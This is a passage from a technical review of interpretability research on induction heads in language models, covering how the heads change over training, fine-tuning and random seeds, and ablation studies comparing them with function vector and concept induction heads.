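| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |

Strong induction heads drop out too, not just weak ones near the cutoff. OLMoE's two most selective heads at 20 billion tokens fall from 165× and 156× to 3× and 1× by the end of training, while another OLMoE head climbs from 25× to 165×. OLMo 1B also loses at least one head, but comparing its first and final sets doesn't show this because the first set has only one head. At least three heads pass at 23 billion tokens. The final set has three heads, but one of them doesn't pass until the last checkpoint, so at least one of the heads that passed at 23 billion tokens must have dropped out.

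A survey of Pythia 1B would therefore count five induction heads at 6 billion tokens and three at 300 billion. Which heads qualify changes more than how many do, so a list of named heads goes out of date faster than a count. With Xu's noise floor as the cutoff, the count instead rises from 20 at step 1,000 to 33 at the end of training, so whether the count rises or falls depends on the cutoff.

Xu also removed the dropouts at formation and again at the end of training to test whether they still contributed to induction. In Pythia 1B, removing the three dropouts lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points at formation but raised it by 0.3 points at the end, when all three had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, one dropout also became a sink, and removing it at the end lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Another, head 1 of layer 6, became a duplicate-token head, and removing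 it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from about 5%.

Xu concludes that this head moved to a different job within the induction circuit. The removal result is fairly strong, because Xu compared it with removing several random sets of heads from the same layer. The explanation is less certain, because the known circuit that uses duplicate-token heads relies on pointer arithmetic, which doesn't work with OLMoE's rotary encoding. Only one model shows this change, so it may be a quirk of that training run. If Xu is right, a count taken late in training leaves out some heads that induction still depends on.

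In all three models, every head that became an attention sink remained one. In OLMo 1B, no heads are sinks at 52 billion tokens, but 70% are at 264 billion. A survey that gives each head a single label could therefore relabel induction heads as sinks between those checkpoints and count fewer induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads that become strong function vector heads, which carry a representation of the prompt's task, first have induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. From about step 16,000 onward, their induction scores fall as their function vector scores rise. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

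Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations for why some function vector heads start with high induction scores that later fall. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a head learn the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more kinds of target. Removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to reconcile with the second explanation. The first doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

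Some of Xu's dropouts could be function vector heads, a category Xu did not include. Random tokens give such a head no task to represent, so it might well attend to the first token and look like an attention sink. Both studies include Pythia 1B, so computing function vector scores for Xu's three dropouts would test this.

### Whether a circuit survives when its heads change

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* examined how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed four simple tasks at different points in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then measured how strongly the heads in that set showed known behaviours, including induction.

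In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. Individual heads often lost their roles later. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 started copying names into the answer at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that behaviour just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

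The researchers worked out the algorithm Pythia-160M uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, including how induction heads help later heads ignore the repeated name. They then measured how much the models relied on each of three links in that circuit at later checkpoints and in larger models, and found that the algorithm stayed much the same. Once the circuit had formed, the measurements were stable and generally above 50%. The set of heads and MLPs in the circuit was also more stable in larger models, although its size sometimes fluctuated a lot during training.

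This study covers only heads that matter for its four tasks, so it doesn't measure how many induction heads a whole model has at each checkpoint. It found that other heads can take over a role, which may explain why Xu's models keep doing induction while their heads change. The researchers didn't determine how that happens.

### Continuing training on a different corpus

Xu examined how new data affects existing induction heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model. The model was trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then for another 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, a different collection. The same five heads had a selectivity of at least 50× at the end of both phases, and their selectivity stayed about constant. The share of attention sinks was 20.1% at both points.

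This is good evidence that a modest change of data doesn't disturb induction heads that have already formed. But both collections are English web text, and the second phase was short. Xu gives its length as about 0.5 billion tokens, although 8,000 steps at the original rate would be about 4.5 billion. Pythia 1B and OLMoE replaced some of their heads over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. A longer run on code or another language would be a harder test.

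### Retraining from different starting weights

The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so head 4 in one model has no special connection to head 4 in the same layer of a model trained from a different random seed. The two models could still have the same number of induction heads in the same layers.

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, but tested code-word retrieval instead of standard induction. In each run, Xu identified the heads whose outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task.

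| Seed | Heads in layer 0 | Heads in layer 5 | Heads in layer 6 | Heads in layer 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 271 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 149 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 256 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 123 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 314 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are similar, but the layers are very different. With seed 42, removing the four layer-0 heads lowered retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other layer-0 heads left it at 85%. At the same checkpoint, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

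The seeds differ less clearly than the table suggests. With seed 271, removing the four selected heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the layer-0 heads with the same numbers as those from seed 42 lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes in the text that both copies use these layer-0 heads, but writes in a figure caption that removing another seed's heads has no effect.

Xu doesn't report removing other layer-0 heads with seed 271, so the drop could come from general damage to the first layer. It could also mean that the selection missed important heads. The selected heads barely stood out with this seed. Their outputs became more varied by 9 to 11 on Xu's scale, and some layer-0 heads may have come close to 11.

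The experiment shows that models with the same design can learn to retrieve a word mainly through layer 0 or with help from much later layers. Induction heads can appear in fewer places, because they can't be in layer 0, and we can't infer from this result how much their number varies between seeds. Xu's larger models each come from a single run. Scoring all the retrained copies of a Pythia model with the same rule would measure this variation directly.

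### Fine-tuning

Many models in use have been fine-tuned for particular tasks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on six datasets, two each for judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions and translating from English to French. They updated every weight, then counted induction heads using a rule based on an elbow in the ranked scores.

| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads in the six fine-tuned copies | Share of all heads |
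|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 24–26 | 17–18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 57–64 | 11–13% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 336 | 33–40 | 10–12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 15–61 | 1–6% |

Li and colleagues applied the same test to the models before fine-tuning but don't report those counts, so the table shows only how much the fine-tuned copies differ from one another. The copies differ little in the three smaller models. Five of the six copies of GPT-2 small have 24 induction heads.

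Llama-2-7B is the exception. The copy fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, has 15 induction heads, while the other five copies have 49 to 61. Question answering doesn't explain the low count, because the copy with 61 was also fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage.

Llama-2-7B's induction head count probably fell by three quarters because of the counting rule, not because fine-tuning destroyed the heads. Fine-tuning changed attention patterns much less in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B, whose count hardly varies. A small change in the scores can move the elbow a long way down the ranking, even within the rule's limits. The procedure as written also uses only one random sequence, which adds noise.

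There is some indirect evidence that induction heads survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the residual stream most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, and the strongest induction heads in larger models are usually much earlier. This evidence is weak because an individual head can change while the residual stream stays nearly the same. Counting the heads that score above a fixed threshold on many random sequences, before and after fine-tuning, would give a clearer answer.

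## What a high score says about a head's work in the model

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show how much a model depends on a head when it reads ordinary text or learns a task from examples. To find out, researchers remove the high-scoring heads and measure what gets worse.

### The removal test

Researchers remove the top-ranked heads, as they do when setting cutoffs, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads, ideally from the same layers. Most studies replace each removed head's output with its average rather than with zero. This keeps the head's constant contribution and removes only the part that varies with the text.

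The result depends heavily on what the researchers measure, because "in-context learning" has two meanings in this literature.

One test is few-shot learning. The prompt contains solved examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", followed by a new question, "Egypt". The measure is how often the model answers correctly.

The other involves no task. It is the gap in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which Olsson and colleagues used:

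token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Long texts repeat names and phrases, so a head that only copies can raise this number without helping the model learn any task.

### Removing the top heads from two large models

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy. In one task, four letters that repeat a pair, such as X H X H, have the label "Foo", and four random letters have the label "Bar". Another task uses one letter followed by three copies of a second letter. A third is the word-pair task, here with four nonsense labels.

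They removed the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. The random heads came from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The prompts had ten examples for the letter tasks and 20 for the word task. Guessing would give 50% on the letter tasks and 25% on the word task.

| Model | Task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
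|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | repeated pair | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | one letter, then three copies | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | repeated pair | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | one letter, then three copies | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
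| InternLM2-20B | word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The paper's headline loss of up to about 32% is the 31.6-point drop on the repeated-pair task when the top 1% of heads are removed from Llama-3-8B. Removing 3% lowers performance by up to 39.8 points. Removing random heads reduces it much less in every row, though not always by a small amount.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven standard language tasks, including question answering, sentiment and hate speech detection. For each, they measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved accuracy, and left out the tasks where examples didn't help. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment it cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate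 speech detection, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones. These are percentages of the benefit, so they can be large even if few answers changed.

A further experiment left the heads in place and blocked only part of their attention. On the word tasks, tokens could not attend to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same category, where the categories included word types, labels, line breaks and colons. On the letter tasks, the block covered only labels, line breaks and colons. In Llama-3-8B, blocking the top 1% of heads reduced performance on the repeated-pair task by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removing them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking generally reduced performance more than removal did, possibly because a blocked head still produces output that may disrupt later layers.

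This is good evidence that the top-scoring heads help with these tasks by looking back at what followed similar items. In Llama-3-8B, the highest-scoring head attended from the "ape" in "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. But Crosbie and Shutova didn't check whether some of the heads they removed were also function vector heads.

### Sparing the function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt added that check. Their 12 models are seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To find function vector heads, they shuffle the answers in a prompt of ten examples, so the examples no longer teach the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task, and measure how much the right answer gains:

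function vector score = P(right answer | shuffled examples, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task, so the heads they chose couldn't be specific to the evaluation tasks.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head is in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the top heads overlap, or one to three heads in a model with 1,024. But the scores are related. In most models, function vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads are at about the same percentile for function vectors.

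Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of heads, chosen by each score. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads became more similar, partly because the two sets overlapped more.

They then removed the top induction heads, except any that also ranked in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in Pythia-70M.

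The ranking reverses when heads are compared by token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more than function vector heads by this measure, although the gap shrinks as models grow.

Kapl and colleagues repeated the test on their three models of the 3-billion-parameter class and found the same split in each. Their results by token position help explain the split. When they removed 9% of heads, the harm from losing function vector heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. An increase in loss that is the same at tokens 50 and 500 cancels out of the token-loss difference. In the ordinary model, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads, even late in the text, but removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.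 So this measure shows which heads help the model gain from longer context, and these may not be the heads it needs most.

They also found that reliance on induction heads depends on how a model is built. Removing larger percentages of induction heads hurt both measures more in the models with copied or reused layers than in the ordinary one. Few-shot performance showed this difference even though the removal spared the top function vector heads. The rule that induction heads barely matter in large models may therefore apply mainly to ordinary transformers.

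### How far the two results fit together

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with a larger role. It used the token-loss measure, studied small models, and didn't separate the two kinds of head. The first two reasons can explain why their results differ from Olsson and colleagues' removal experiments on small models, but not why they differ from those of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any of the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

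The remaining explanation is the overlap between the two kinds of head, which may not be enough. A function vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction ranks about 50th to 100th out of 1,024. Removing the top 20% of heads by induction score would remove most of these heads, but removing the top 10 or 31 would usually miss them. Removing one or two heads that score high on both measures could still do a lot of damage, and Crosbie and Shutova's results don't rule this out.

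The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the examples, so a head can find it by copying the label from a similar example. Yin and Steinhardt say the answers to their tasks are not in the prompt. Copying helps little there, and a head that conveys the task, such as "give the capital", helps more.

The blocking experiment doesn't settle the matter either. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes function vector heads as attending mainly to the last item in each example. In Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, that item is the label, so blocking attention from each colon to earlier labels would disable a function vector head as well as an induction head. A better test would rerun their tasks with the same blocking but leave the top function vector heads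 unblocked.

Sparing a head that scores high on both measures also removes its contribution from the induction side of the comparison, even if the model was using it for induction. The experiment shows that induction heads with low function vector scores do little for few-shot accuracy in large models, but it doesn't show which ability the model was using in heads that score high on both.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some function vector heads in three Pythia models work against the right answer. Zeroing their outputs raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting. Removing a whole group of function vector heads therefore measures the net effect of helpful and harmful heads. Similarly, removing heads chosen by prefix-matching score can remove both copying heads and copy-suppression heads.

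### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues tested something closer to what the score measures. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word in the middle. They then measured the probability of each word in the list coming next, averaged over 5,000 shuffles.

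Five of the eight models showed a clear peak at the word just after the earlier copy. Base Gemma gave that word a probability of 7.1%, compared with 0.2% for an even spread over the list. Removing the 20 heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability to 5.3%, and removing 30 lowered it to 0.2%. The heads ranked 21st to 30th thus mattered more than the top 20, at least once the top 20 were gone. In base Qwen, removing 50 heads lowered the probability from 0.17% to 0.01%.

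Llama hardly showed the effect, at about 0.1% with or without its top heads, even though it has strong induction heads. One matching word in a long list may be too little to produce the effect in Llama.

Removing random heads raised the probability of the next word in every model except base Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally work against this kind of recall, and copy-suppression heads could be among them. They excluded the top 300 induction heads from the random sets but didn't match the layers, so their control is weaker than Crosbie and Shutova's. The probabilities barely change between 100 and 300 random heads, possibly because the code stopped removing heads after about 100.

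They then gave models ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy except the last, which the model had to copy itself. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn this task reliably. The table gives the probability that a model followed each recalled letter with the next one in the list.

| Model | All heads | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | Top 100 removed | Random 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
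| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads clearly harms recall more than removing 50 random heads. The comparison is not very informative at 100 heads, which is 10% or more of all heads, because removing that many at random also ruins recall in three of the four models.

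Induction heads also help when the model has to match more than one token. *Beyond Semantics* hid five three-word sequences with the same middle word in long random text, then gave the model the first two words of one sequence. Removing the top induction heads often spread the model's prediction over the endings of the other sequences.

### Heads that copy whole words

Some heads do a kind of induction that a test on random tokens can't detect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues describe concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of the next token. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

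Their test uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains random tokens, the word, and then the same random tokens again. In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half. The researchers run the corrupted prompt but insert one head's output from the clean run at the last position before the word should start. If this makes the word's *second* token more likely one step later, the head is probably carrying the whole word. For ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the effect on the next token.

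A token induction head attends to the next token to copy, while a concept induction head attends to the last token of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. The prefix-matching score measures only attention to the next token to copy. Some concept heads still get moderate scores, up to 0.20 in Llama-2-7B. A survey with a cutoff of 0.1 or 0.15 might count such a head for the wrong reason, and one with a cutoff of 0.3 would miss it.

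Few heads rank near the top on both copying measures. Across all heads, the two measures are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. The prefix-matching score tracks literal copying, with a correlation of 0.63 in Llama-2-7B, but it accounts for only about 40% of the variation in how much each head raises the next token's probability.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, which was a translation of the first, its synonyms or antonyms, or an exact copy. In Llama-2-7B, removing token induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation intact, and removing concept induction heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either kind of head can do it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the effects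 of removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

With its top 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text that it had previously copied exactly, for example replacing "in many cases" with "many times". Llama-3-8B, with the same number removed, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression meant to do the same thing. So a model can lose most of its ability to copy text word for word and still reproduce what a passage means.

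Concept induction heads are related to function vector heads but do a different job. The strongest concept head in each of the two Llama models is also its strongest function vector head, and the two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers took head outputs from a prompt translating one word between two languages and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word between two other languages. Inserting the concept heads' outputs changed which word the model translated, while inserting the function vector heads' outputs changed the language of the answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Yin and Steinhardt may have found token induction heads less important because exact copying probably isn't much use in most few-shot tasks.

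### Heads that match roles instead of tokens

Yang and colleagues found another kind in Llama-3-70B, which they call symbolic induction heads. Their prompts contain two examples of a rule, such as "dog cup dog" and "sun map sun", and then an unfinished third, "key hat", which the model should complete with "key". They used random tokens so the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases, and the model was right 95% of the time. Copying a token from an earlier example would give the wrong answer, because each example uses different tokens.

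They propose that the model solves this in three steps:

1. Heads in early layers mark each token with its role in the example, such as "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict the next role from the earlier examples.
3. Retrieval heads in later layers find the token in the current example that has that role.

To find the symbolic induction heads, the researchers compared prompts in which the same token played different roles. They inserted one head's output from one prompt into the other and checked whether the answer changed to the token with the other role. Removing the top heads of each type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers as a control, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result.

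The symbolic induction score has a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with the function vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same heads, and that ordinary induction heads are a separate set. The 0.13 correlation doesn't establish that the two sets are separate, because a few heads with very high scores can dominate a correlation. Symbolic heads could still rank fairly high for prefix matching, as Yin and Steinhardt's function vector heads do.

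*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the link with function vectors directly in Gemma-2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA rules ("dog cup dog") and from 11% to 89% on ABB rules ("dog cup cup"). The researchers then removed the seven symbolic induction heads, which should not change accuracy if the function vector already contains what these heads write. Accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA, so the function vector replaced the heads' output fully for ABB and only partly for ABA.

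### Training a model to have fewer induction heads

Removing heads from a finished model shows what that model depends on, but not whether it needed induction heads to learn its other abilities. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this by changing the number of induction heads during training. They trained two models with the Pythia 1B design on 41.7 billion tokens. One trained normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match.

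In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In a second model, for which the researchers ignored selected tokens, only one did. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued random repeated sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the second model, with fewer induction heads, did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens they ignored, not how many.

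Tasks that need new answers, such as naming a capital, were much less affected. Across 34 such tasks, the normal model averaged 20.6% and the model with few induction heads 19.5%. In some tasks, the right answer appeared among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the other model rose to 22.1%, so part of the normal model's few-shot score came from copying. Among tasks where the answer is always in the prompt, the model with few induction heads did worse on all but one of those that showed a significant difference.

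The token-loss difference fell sharply in the model that copied less. When the researchers measured it only at positions that copying can't predict, the two models did about equally well, and the sudden improvement early in normal training disappeared. So the token-loss difference, which had made induction heads look like the main source of in-context learning, mostly reflects how often text repeats itself. All the accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one run per model, although two further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter pair showed similar trends.

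Even for literal copying, a high score doesn't guarantee that a head helps. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the normal model, two lowered the probability of the correct token. In the model trained to copy less, six did. *Reading Without a Reader* found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, but removing the top head had a large effect on copying only in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M. The effect was smaller in Pythia-410M and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer hurt copying at least as much as removing the head.

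A count of induction heads is evidence that a model can continue a literal repeat. Llama-3-8B has about 31, or 3% of its heads, but that count doesn't show what share of the model's in-context learning they do. Two models with the same count could differ widely in how well they learn a task from examples, because much of that ability depends on function vector heads and concept induction heads, which a random-token test isn't designed to find.
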